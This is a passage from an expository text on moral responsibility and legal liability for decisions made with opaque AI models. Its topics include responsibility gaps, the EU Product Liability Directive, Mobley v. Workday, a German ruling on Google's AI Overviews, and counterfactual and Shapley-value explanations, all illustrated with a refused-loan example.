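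Lang and colleagues think developers and hospitals are in this position because they knew about the gaps and chose to use the model anyway. But if they chose knowingly and are wrong to refuse to answer for that choice, it is unclear why nobody may blame them for refusing. In practice, a patient whose hospital refused could complain that it had acted wrongly, but would still have no explanation.

One solution is to require people to accept responsibility before they use the model. The bank could buy only from developers that agree in the contract to investigate disputed scores. The applicant could then rely on that commitment, but the developer would be under an ordinary obligation rather than volunteering after the harm. Under Kiener's strict answerability, the developer could not decline the duty, though it could still break it.

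An employer could also abuse such a requirement. The bank might make its loan officers sign a statement accepting responsibility for every score they confirm. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a similar danger with self-driving cars, that people will unfairly blame the human user, who had no say in the design.

### Whether a gap can be a good thing

Danaher argues that people should sometimes leave a responsibility gap open. The argument concerns tragic choices, in which a person cannot meet all of their obligations and cannot show that one outweighs the others. A doctor with two patients who both need the only ventilator may face such a choice. Whichever patient gets it, the doctor fails the other and may feel guilty.

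People facing a tragic choice may persuade themselves that it was easy, take responsibility and live with the guilt, or leave the choice to someone else, who then bears the distress. Danaher thinks that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare everyone this distress, because present-day machines do not suffer. But this works only if people don't then look for a human to blame for the outcome.

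Danaher limits the proposal to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not remove responsibility, so hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources remain as responsible for the allocation as if they had decided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if every possible allocation would wrong someone, just as people in a dispute may reasonably agree to an arbitrator without being responsible for the ruling. Danaher also argues that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it.

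Even if that is right, powerful organisations could exploit the argument. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their own responsibility by having a technology take an action, so that others cannot demand an account of the results. In one of their examples, described by Danaher, Facebook's automated system had facilitated antisemitic advertisements. Facebook promised to change its practices but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility for what had already happened. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes that people openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. Social insurance funds could compensate those who suffer unexpected harm.

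Refusing the loan would not pass that test. The bank did not have to choose between two deserving applicants, and it had no morally important reason to mark someone down for repaying early.

Mainz and colleagues defend responsibility gaps without relying on tragic choices. They imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to process applications for financial aid. Both would make the same kinds of errors equally often. If an official wrongly refuses someone, the applicant loses money and the official becomes responsible for a wrong. If the AI system wrongly refuses someone, the applicant still loses money, but nobody becomes responsible for a wrong.

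According to Mainz and colleagues, being responsible for a wrong makes a person's life worse even if nobody ever finds out. They ask readers to imagine hearing that their daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora, in which one attacked and the other only defended herself. Most parents would hope that Anna was not the attacker, and Mainz and colleagues think this hope would be reasonable even if both had died and nobody else would ever know the truth.

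One objection is that automation also deprives people of the good of making right decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply with an example in which a correct decision earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Someone who judges two job applications correctly gets 20 points. Someone who judges three correctly but rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice also gets 30 − 10 = 20. They argue that since most people would rather be in the first position, avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than doing right. But the example depends on the prejudice, so we can conclude little from it about officials who make honest mistakes, and an honest mistake may not make anyone's life much worse.

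More seriously, the official gains at the applicant's expense. Both procedures wrongly refuse the same number of people, but only the official can regret a mistake and correct it. Mainz and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome gaps, and accept that other reasons may outweigh it in most real cases.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) asked instead how people could design systems so that gaps in responsibility don't arise. They set two conditions for "meaningful human control". Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

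A black-box model could in principle meet the tracking condition, which concerns how a system behaves rather than whether anyone can read its rules. A trained dog can respond reliably to its handler's purposes even though nobody can read its brain. The bank lends mainly because an applicant is likely to repay, so a model that lowers an applicant's score for repaying early fails to track that reason.

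The bank could have discovered this by submitting the same application with and without the early repayment. Such tests are better at revealing failures than at ruling them out, because people can test only the inputs they think of.

The tracing condition requires one person to understand enough about the model. No black-box model can meet it if understanding means knowing the rules, but a careful engineer or a well-informed bank manager could understand enough if it means knowing how well the model works, for whom, and where it tends to fail. Nobody in the loan case had even this second kind of understanding, because each party knew something the others did not.

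The bank could still comply on paper by giving an officer an afternoon's training and the title of "responsible person". That officer might understand the model reasonably well and still have no power to change it or stop the bank from using it. The two conditions are also more useful before a harm than after it. If the bank failed to meet them, control was missing, but that does not settle who should answer to the applicant.

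### What the answers mean for the refused loan

The table applies each answer to the three parties closest to the decision.

| | Developer | Bank | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | To blame, because it skipped checks that would have revealed the fault | To blame if it relied on the developer's overall test results when it could have run its own checks | Largely excused, having chosen neither the model nor the checks |
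| Denial of the gap | To blame for ordinary carelessness | To blame only if it was careless | Not to blame for an honest mistake |
| Strict answerability (Kiener) | Must answer for the data and the testing | Must answer for choosing and using the model | Must answer for confirming the refusal |
| Volunteering (Lang and colleagues) | Should offer to find the fault and prevent repeats | Should offer to explain the refusal and make amends | Should share the bank's task, but not bear it alone |
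| Welcoming gaps (Danaher; Mainz and colleagues) | No excuse, because the choice was not tragic | No excuse, and a risk of agency laundering | Some benefit in not being responsible for a wrong |
| Meaningful human control | Failed to make the model track the bank's reasons | Failed to ensure that anyone understood the model well enough | Had the power to overrule the score, but too little understanding to use it well |

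Most of these answers count against the developer because it could have found the fault. They differ if the developer was careful when it sold the model and the cause of the refusal was undetectable. The applicant would then have nobody to blame under tracing, and Tigard would say that no responsibility was missing. Kiener would still require the developer to answer, while Lang and colleagues would say that a developer who refused to answer acted wrongly but was not to blame.

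## Who is legally liable for the harm?

If a court concludes, as a philosopher might, that nobody is responsible for a refused loan, the applicant bears the loss. Much therefore depends on what the applicant has to prove, because the bank and the developer hold most of the facts, some of them in a form nobody can read.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The person who sues, called the claimant, generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove a lack of care. In many countries, for example, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it escapes and injures someone, even if the cage was well built.

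Opacity makes a lack of care hard to prove. A reasonable developer would have asked what the code "closed" covered, and the careless developer in the loan case did not. But the applicant knows only about the refusal and perhaps the score of 0.30, not about the code, the data supplier, or the fact that repaying a loan early lowered the score. A low score is weak evidence of carelessness, since even a well-built model gives low scores to some people who would have repaid.

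Causation is even harder to prove. The applicant would have to show that the bank would have granted the loan without the carelessness. Showing that the carelessness lowered the score is not enough, because if a corrected model would have given 0.50, the bank would still have refused under its threshold of 0.55. To find out, someone would have to correct the data, retrain the model and rerun the application, which the applicant cannot do. Even the developer could not be sure of the answer, because training starts from random values and the new model might differ from the old one in other ways.

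If the developer was careful, a negligence claim fails even if everyone agrees on the facts. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to other people.

Strict liability removes that obstacle by moving the loss from the person harmed to the company that sold the product. It helps less with opacity, because the claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Both can be difficult to prove with a black-box model.

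### Software as a product

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and counts the company that develops it as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that go on the market or into use after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

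The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It also does not treat information as a product, so nobody is liable under these rules for the contents of an e-book. The data supplier's position is therefore unclear, because a component of a product can be intangible, but a set of loan records looks a lot like information.

A company that only uses a model is not liable under the directive. It can become liable if it sells the model under its own name, builds one for its own use, or modifies someone else's model so heavily that it performs differently and poses new risks. A hospital that retrained a purchased model on its own patients' data might therefore become liable as a manufacturer.

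A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. This weakens any defence by the makers of the skin cancer detector that they expected some misdiagnoses, and they cannot escape liability by disclosing the error rate. But one misdiagnosis does not prove a defect, since the public may not be entitled to expect a detector that never errs. The makers' position is weaker if a court treats the detector, like a smoke alarm, as a product meant to prevent harm, because the directive requires courts to consider whether such a product failed to do so.

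Matthias thought that nobody was responsible for the self-adjusting lift's behaviour because the manufacturer could not predict it. The directive rules out that excuse too. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that this behaviour causes. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose. They are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles that follow.) Under the directive, the decision to sell an unpredictable lift is reason enough to hold the manufacturer liable for such harm. The executive who missed a meeting would still get no compensation, because the directive does not cover that kind of loss.

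### Proving a defect in a model nobody can read

Article 10 ordinarily requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but it makes exceptions. These are easiest to follow in a case the directive clearly covers. In the example from Lang and colleagues, a black-box model classed a malignant tumour as benign, the radiologist ordered no biopsy, and the patient died. Suppose the patient's family sues the developer.

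If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must, at the family's request, order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The developer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the information it has, and the court can require it to present complicated material in an understandable form. For example, the family could ask for a breakdown of the model's errors by type of tumour even if the developer had never produced one. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

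Disclosure deals with secrecy but not with complexity, so the family's expert might still be unable to say why the model called this tumour benign. For such cases Article 10 provides a further presumption. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the family meets two conditions:

- Despite the disclosure, it faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
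- It shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

Recital 48, which explains the first condition, lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case complex, and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The family has to argue that the difficulties are excessive, but need not prove it.

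The second condition still requires evidence. If the developer's results showed that the model missed this type of tumour far more often than others, they would help show a likely defect. To show a likely causal link, the family might call a doctor to testify that a biopsy would have led to treatment in time. If the family could show only that the model was opaque and the patient had died, it would probably lose. The directive does not define "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national law often requires, so the standard must be lower, but courts will have to decide by how much.

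The developer can then try to rebut the presumption or deny that the difficulties were excessive. But because it cannot read the model's rules either, it could not show from the parameters that the model had judged this tumour on sound grounds, and would have to rely on tests. Opacity mostly hurts the person who has to prove fault under negligence, but once a presumption applies, it hurts the developer, particularly one that tested little.

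Other presumptions need less argument. The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A product that lacks the legally required means of keeping logs counts as breaking such a safety rule. Otherwise, a manufacturer could benefit from not having records that might have been evidence against it.

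The directive also partly addresses the problem of many hands. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, without waiting for the companies to work out their shares, which Coeckelbergh identified as the hard part. A company's liability is not reduced because an outsider also contributed to the harm, though it may be if the injured person was partly at fault.

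### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer of a black-box model could invoke this "development risk defence" by arguing that if the best experts cannot read the model's rules, nobody could have known that one of them was bad.

The standard is stricter than this argument assumes. Under recital 52 of the European Union directive, the test is "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the developer itself knew. A developer that did what reasonable developers do would normally win a negligence case, but under the directive it would lose if better methods existed that would have revealed the defect. The outcome also depends on whether anyone could have discovered that a defect existed, and people can often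 do that by testing a model without reading its rules.

The loan case can test the defence, leaving aside for now whether the directive covers refused loans. The defence would fail for the careless developer, who could have asked the lender what "closed" meant, or compared the scores of people who had repaid early with those of similar borrowers who had not.

The careful developer, whose model gives a low score to a rare combination of harmless details, has a better argument that the defect was undiscoverable, since no reasonable test would have covered that combination. But anyone could have revealed the low score by running an application with those details through the finished model. If a defect counts as discoverable whenever a known method would reveal it when applied to the right case, almost every fault in a model that has stopped learning is discoverable. If it counts only when a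 thorough search with the best methods would realistically have found it, the careful developer may escape liability. The second reading seems more plausible, because under the first the defence would almost never apply to software. The directive's text does not settle which reading is correct, and no court has yet applied the directive to a product sold under it.

Developers may also be held to knowledge that emerges after a sale, because the relevant knowledge includes what became available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. A developer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Suppose a developer sells a model in 2027 and is still updating it in 2028, when researchers publish a better method for finding faults. The developer may not be able to defend itself by arguing that the fault could not have been found in 2027.

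Some claimants will not face this defence. Member states that already deny it to manufacturers can keep their rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Others can abolish it later for specific categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest. Compensation for the same undiscoverable defect could therefore depend on the country.

### Which losses the directive covers

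None of this helps the refused applicant, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

| What happened | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies after a model misses a tumour | Yes |
| A defective product causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A software fault deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, though there may be no loss to compensate if the owner can restore them free of charge |
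| A software fault deletes a company's accounts | No, because the data are for professional use |
| A faulty score leads a bank to refuse a loan | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A model rejects job applicants because of their age | No, because discrimination is not enough by itself |

A pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data. If the applicant had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the extra interest would be such a loss. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, along with discrimination and privacy infringements, unless the claimant has also suffered damage that the directive covers.

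An applicant who became ill after the refusal might try to claim for the illness. But the directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a court might doubt that a credit score can be unsafe in the way a car can. The debts of the Dutch parents whom the tax authorities accused of fraud would also be hard to claim for under these rules, because debts are economic losses.

The directive leaves other routes to compensation open, including contract, data protection law, discrimination law and negligence. In a negligence claim, the applicant again has to prove fault and causation without the directive's presumptions, and courts in England and Germany are generally reluctant to compensate pure economic loss. So the rules that deal best with opacity apply to physical harm, while many decisions made using black-box models, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits, mainly cause other kinds of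 harm.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have narrowed this gap. It covered fault-based claims and was not limited to physical damage. A court could have presumed that a developer's or deployer's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In the loan case, the applicant would not have had to trace how the developer's carelessness about the code produced a 0.30, but would still have had to prove that carelessness, so the careful developer would not have been liable.

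The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the withdrawal divided the European Parliament in an October 2026 debate. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of the Socialists and Democrats, called it "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that when a phone charger explodes in a house, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI systems, parts of which are not yet in force.

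If software makes a device catch fire, the revised Product Liability Directive already makes the manufacturer liable. The directive does not cover people who lose money or opportunities, so their losses are a stronger argument for a new law than the comparison with the charger. Kokalari's reply does not answer this argument, because a company can owe duties to a regulator without owing anything to the person it harmed.

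### *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law can cover some of these losses, and an American lawsuit is testing whether the company that made the software can also be liable under it. Workday supplies human resources software to employers, including tools that screen job applicants. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), Derek Mobley, who began applying for jobs through Workday's platform in 2018, alleges that its tools unlawfully rejected applications to more than 100 jobs. Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, but it dismissed the charge in November 2022. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

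Workday did not employ Mobley and had no job to offer, so it was unclear whether laws written for employers applied to it. In January 2024 the court dismissed the complaint because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency" (*Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Law and the Workplace blog, 2024). The court allowed him to file a new complaint, in which he added the claim that Workday was either an indirect employer or an agent of the employers.

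On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the last of these theories, that Workday can be liable as an agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. If employers delegate part of their hiring to Workday, it can be liable for how it does that part, much as an outside recruiter would be. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) notes that the judge drew no distinction between the actions of AI and those of humans. If she had, employers could escape discrimination law by replacing a recruiter with a program.

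The judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination, which would have required evidence of what somebody at Workday wanted, but let the claim of "disparate impact" proceed. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. This matters for black-box models because the plaintiffs can rely largely on who passed the screening and who did not, even if nobody can say why the software rejected any particular person.

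In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. Workday had objected that its tools affect applicants differently at each employer, partly because a tool may train itself on that employer's workforce. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge nonetheless found a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The applicants had different qualifications but shared the alleged injury of being unable to compete on equal terms. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

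Certification does not mean the age claim is strong. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the bar at this first stage is low. After the two sides exchange evidence, employers typically ask the court to break up the group, and the court examines the facts more closely. Workday's objection could become stronger at that stage. If its tools learn different rules for different employers, the plaintiffs may have to prove their case about many models rather than one.

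The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley against Workday's attempt to end the case in 2024. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, since the order concerns only government enforcement, but they have to do more of the work on their cases themselves.

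The plaintiffs later amended their complaint again, and on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin rejected most of Workday's objections to the changes. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not protect people outside California applying for jobs elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the judge disagreed because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. A software company can therefore face claims under its home state's law for screening applicants outside that state. The judge also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

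None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. When judges consider a motion to dismiss, they assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and ask whether the law would then provide a remedy. Mobley and the other plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's tools disadvantaged protected groups, and that employers gave Workday enough of a role in hiring to make it their agent. Workday denies the allegations and says that its software assesses only qualifications, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

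Even a victory for Mobley would be of limited use to the applicant in the loan case, because the agency ruling interprets employment laws, which do not govern lending. Having repaid a loan early is also not a protected characteristic, so marking people down for it is unlawful discrimination only if it particularly disadvantages a protected group.

### "Users can check for themselves"

Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions, which passes responsibility to the employers who use them. Google similarly tried to pass responsibility to the readers of its AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates above the ordinary results. Two related publishing companies in Munich had sued after searches for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced false summaries. One summary began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. The system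 had confused the publishers with other companies and asserted connections that none of the linked pages mentioned.

At the hearing, Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust information from AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I rejected this defence in its *Final Judgment* (2026) of 28 May, reasoning that an author remains responsible for a statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. The court compared the summaries to a newspaper's front page, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article inside corrects it, since many people read no further. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

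The court understood control differently from Matthias. Google could not have predicted these particular sentences, so on Matthias's view it lacked control over them. The court held Google responsible because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms. Google could also have checked the summaries against their source pages, at the latest when the publishers complained, but did not. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the system's unpredictability counted against the company. The false summaries had disappeared by the time of the judgment, but the court still saw a risk of repetition, partly because nothing prevented the algorithms from producing them again.

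Another reason was that the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had not made the false statements. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, as search engines are for ordinary results, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would have no adequate remedy. The judges treated the prospect of a responsibility gap as a reason to hold somebody liable, which reverses the philosophical argument for such a gap.

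The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. It is an interim order to stop making the statements, which German law grants without proof of fault, and it awarded the publishers no damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar decisions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different branches of German law, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. In Canada, Air Canada lost a case over a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the airline had argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

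The court's ruling also confirms the weakness in Kokalari's argument about the AI Act. The court considered whether the Act applied to the dispute and concluded that the provisions already in force only let people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies they had under other laws. The publishers won under Germany's civil code.

In the loan case, the developer might say that the loan officer could have checked the score. The Munich reasoning does not apply exactly, because the officer is a trained employee who can overrule the model, whereas the readers were members of the public. Yet the readers were better placed to check in one respect, because they could open the linked pages and see that none of them connected the publishers with the other companies in the summary. The officer could not see from the screen that early repayment had lowered the score. Since the defence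 failed in Munich even though readers could easily check the sources, it should be harder to sustain in the loan case, where the officer had no sources to consult.

### Contracts that shift the loss

The company that a court orders to pay may not bear the final cost, because the bank and the developer could have agreed before the sale on who would cover such losses. In an indemnity, one party promises to reimburse the other for certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over a year.

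Suppose a court ordered the bank to pay €100,000 to wrongly refused applicants, and the contract capped the developer's liability to the bank at €20,000. The bank would bear at least €80,000 of the loss, even though the developer had skipped the checks that would have prevented it. Such a cap gives the developer little financial reason to ask what the code "closed" means, and the bank, which has a strong reason to ask, has never seen the training data.

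The applicants are not parties to this contract, so it cannot take away their rights. For the harms it covers, the Product Liability Directive explicitly bars contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes to an injured person. Companies can still agree among themselves who bears the loss. A manufacturer that has paid compensation can normally try to recover some of it from the maker of a defective component, but the directive allows the manufacturer to waive this right in a contract with a small software company whose software it builds into a larger product. The European Union justified this exception by the need for innovation in software. An injured person can still sue the small company directly, but a manufacturer that signed the waiver cannot recover compensation from that company, so it has more reason to test the software before using it.

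The bank could try to negotiate a higher cap, but it still would not know which applicants the model was marking down or why. It could also ask for what it lacked when it refused the loan, such as definitions of the codes in the training data and the right to run its own tests before and after buying the model.

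## How can patterns in a model's predictions be found without reading its rules?

A bank that has the right to test a model can submit made-up applications and see what scores come back. Several methods based on this idea look for prediction patterns, meaning regularities in how the outputs vary with the inputs or across groups of people. They use these patterns to produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method works out afterwards.

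Suppose the bank tests the model by taking the refused loan application, which scored 0.30, and replacing the applicant's income, postcode or both with values typical of past borrowers, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.70 | Approve |
| Applicant's | Typical | 0.60 | Approve |
| Typical | Applicant's | 0.50 | Refuse |
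| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.30 | Refuse |

The applicant would have got the loan with a typical postcode, but not with a typical income. The bank learned this without looking at the model's parameters. However, all four applications include the loan that the applicant repaid early, so comparing them reveals nothing about the fault that the code "closed" introduced.

### The smallest change that would have changed the decision

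Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have made the loan at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation. Many are possible for any decision, and Wachter and colleagues look for one that changes the inputs as little as possible. They do so by finding the altered application *x′* that minimises

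λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real application, *f*(*x′*) is the score of the altered one, *y′* is the score the applicant needed, and *d* measures how much the two applications differ. The first part is small if the altered application scores close to *y′*, and the second is small if little has changed. λ sets the weight of the first part, and the search raises λ until the score is close enough to *y′*.

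For a neural network, this search works much like training, except that it adjusts the application instead of the model's parameters. To search efficiently, the software needs to calculate how tiny changes to the application affect the score, which requires access to the model's files. A bank that can only submit applications has to search by trial and error.

The result depends on how the searcher measures distance. Wachter and colleagues take the change in each input, divide it by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of people's values from the middle value), and add up the results. If the median absolute deviation of income is £8,000, a rise of £4,000 counts as 0.5. A postcode isn't a number, so somebody has to decide how much a change of postcode counts.

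The formula also needs adjusting for inputs that change in jumps. The applicant needed a score of 0.55, but the squared term treats 0.50 and 0.60 as equally good because each misses by 0.05. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) gives a version that avoids this by considering only changes that produce the desired decision and choosing the smallest. In the loan case, changing the postcode produces that decision, but changing the income to a typical one does not.

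Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for the changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, the results included impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, and a race partway between the codes for black and white. After they rescaled the distances and allowed only the two codes for race, the results made sense. One student would have needed an exam score of 34.0 to get an average prediction. For two black students, the closest change was to have a higher exam score and be white.

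That result shows that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. None of the explanations for white students involved a change of race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the predictions for those students, because each counterfactual describes only some of what a decision depends on. Similarly, in the loan case, the explanation "a typical postcode would have been enough" leaves out income, which the table shows also mattered. It doesn't establish why the model responds to postcodes or whether that is fair.

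### When a correct counterfactual gives bad advice

A counterfactual explanation shows that the model would decide differently on one altered application, but people read it as advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in her account, and is refused a loan. She learns that she would have got it with a balance of $14,000, so she plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year. Two years later she has the $14,000, but she is also 34 and better paid, and the bank's model may refuse an applicant with that combination. It may even refuse her for having saved more than $14,000.

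Such erratic behaviour is possible because a complex model can have a jagged boundary between approvals and refusals. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. They also prove that if the explanation does not keep working in some region around either the counterfactual or the original application, it carries no reliable information about how the model behaves.

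They propose that the bank find out how far the advice holds and tell the applicant. In one of their examples, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the applicant needs savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the accompanying card, more savings would also work and housing makes no difference, but the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account. A bank could give the refused applicant a similar warning, because the score of 0.60 is based on moving to a typical postcode and keeping the same income, job and savings. Few people who move house meet all those conditions.

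No method can remove this problem altogether. Suppose a model approves applicants who either change jobs or move house, but refuses those who do neither or both. For someone who has done neither, neither change is certain to lead to approval, because making the other change as well would lead to a refusal. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can always find an explanation that consists entirely of new values and guarantees a different decision regardless of the other inputs. They distinguish five types of counterfactual and find that nearly all existing methods produce just one, which guarantees a different decision only if everything else stays the same.

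Finding the smallest change can also be hard. With two inputs and two values for each, the bank had four combinations to check. The Nubank model described earlier has 291 prepared features, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 4 × 10⁸⁷ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Artelt and colleagues report that efficient methods, which avoid checking every combination, exist for single decision trees, simple linear classifiers, and models in which raising an input can push the decision in only one direction.

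For neural networks and for models that add up many decision trees, the problem is "NP-hard". This means an algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also solve a vast class of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Artelt and colleagues also prove that, if none exists, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer even within an exponentially large factor of the best one. Their proofs cover yes-or-no inputs and the worst cases. In practice, rougher searches often find useful explanations.

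A bank can tell an applicant that a certain change would have reversed the decision, because it can check by running the model. But it often can't promise that no easier change would have worked, unless the model is of a type that makes this easy to check.

Evidence is also mixed on whether counterfactuals help people understand a model. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model's prediction. Those who also saw a range of values that would have changed the prediction estimated significantly better than those who saw no explanation, and were more willing to let the AI decide. Those who saw a single counterfactual did not estimate significantly better than those who saw no explanation. When participants later guessed the model's predictions for other houses,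 no group did significantly better than the rest. Röber and colleagues conclude that explanations may help people interpret individual predictions without enabling them to reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Dividing up the fall in the score

The applicant might want to know how much each input lowered the score. Together, income and postcode lowered it by 0.40, from 0.70 to 0.30. If the bank changes one input at a time, the drop it measures for each depends on the order. If it first switches from the typical income to the applicant's, the score falls by 0.10, and switching the postcode then lowers it by another 0.30. If it switches the postcode first, the score falls by 0.20, and switching the income lowers it by another 0.20.

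The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players who contribute more in some combinations than in others. His solution takes every order in which the players could join and averages what each one adds. Applied to a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

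The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have typical ones. The second bracket is the change in the score when input *i* switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* switch before *i*.

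With two inputs, that share is always ½, so the calculation is short:

- Income: ½(0.60 − 0.70) + ½(0.30 − 0.50) = −0.15
- Postcode: ½(0.50 − 0.70) + ½(0.30 − 0.60) = −0.25

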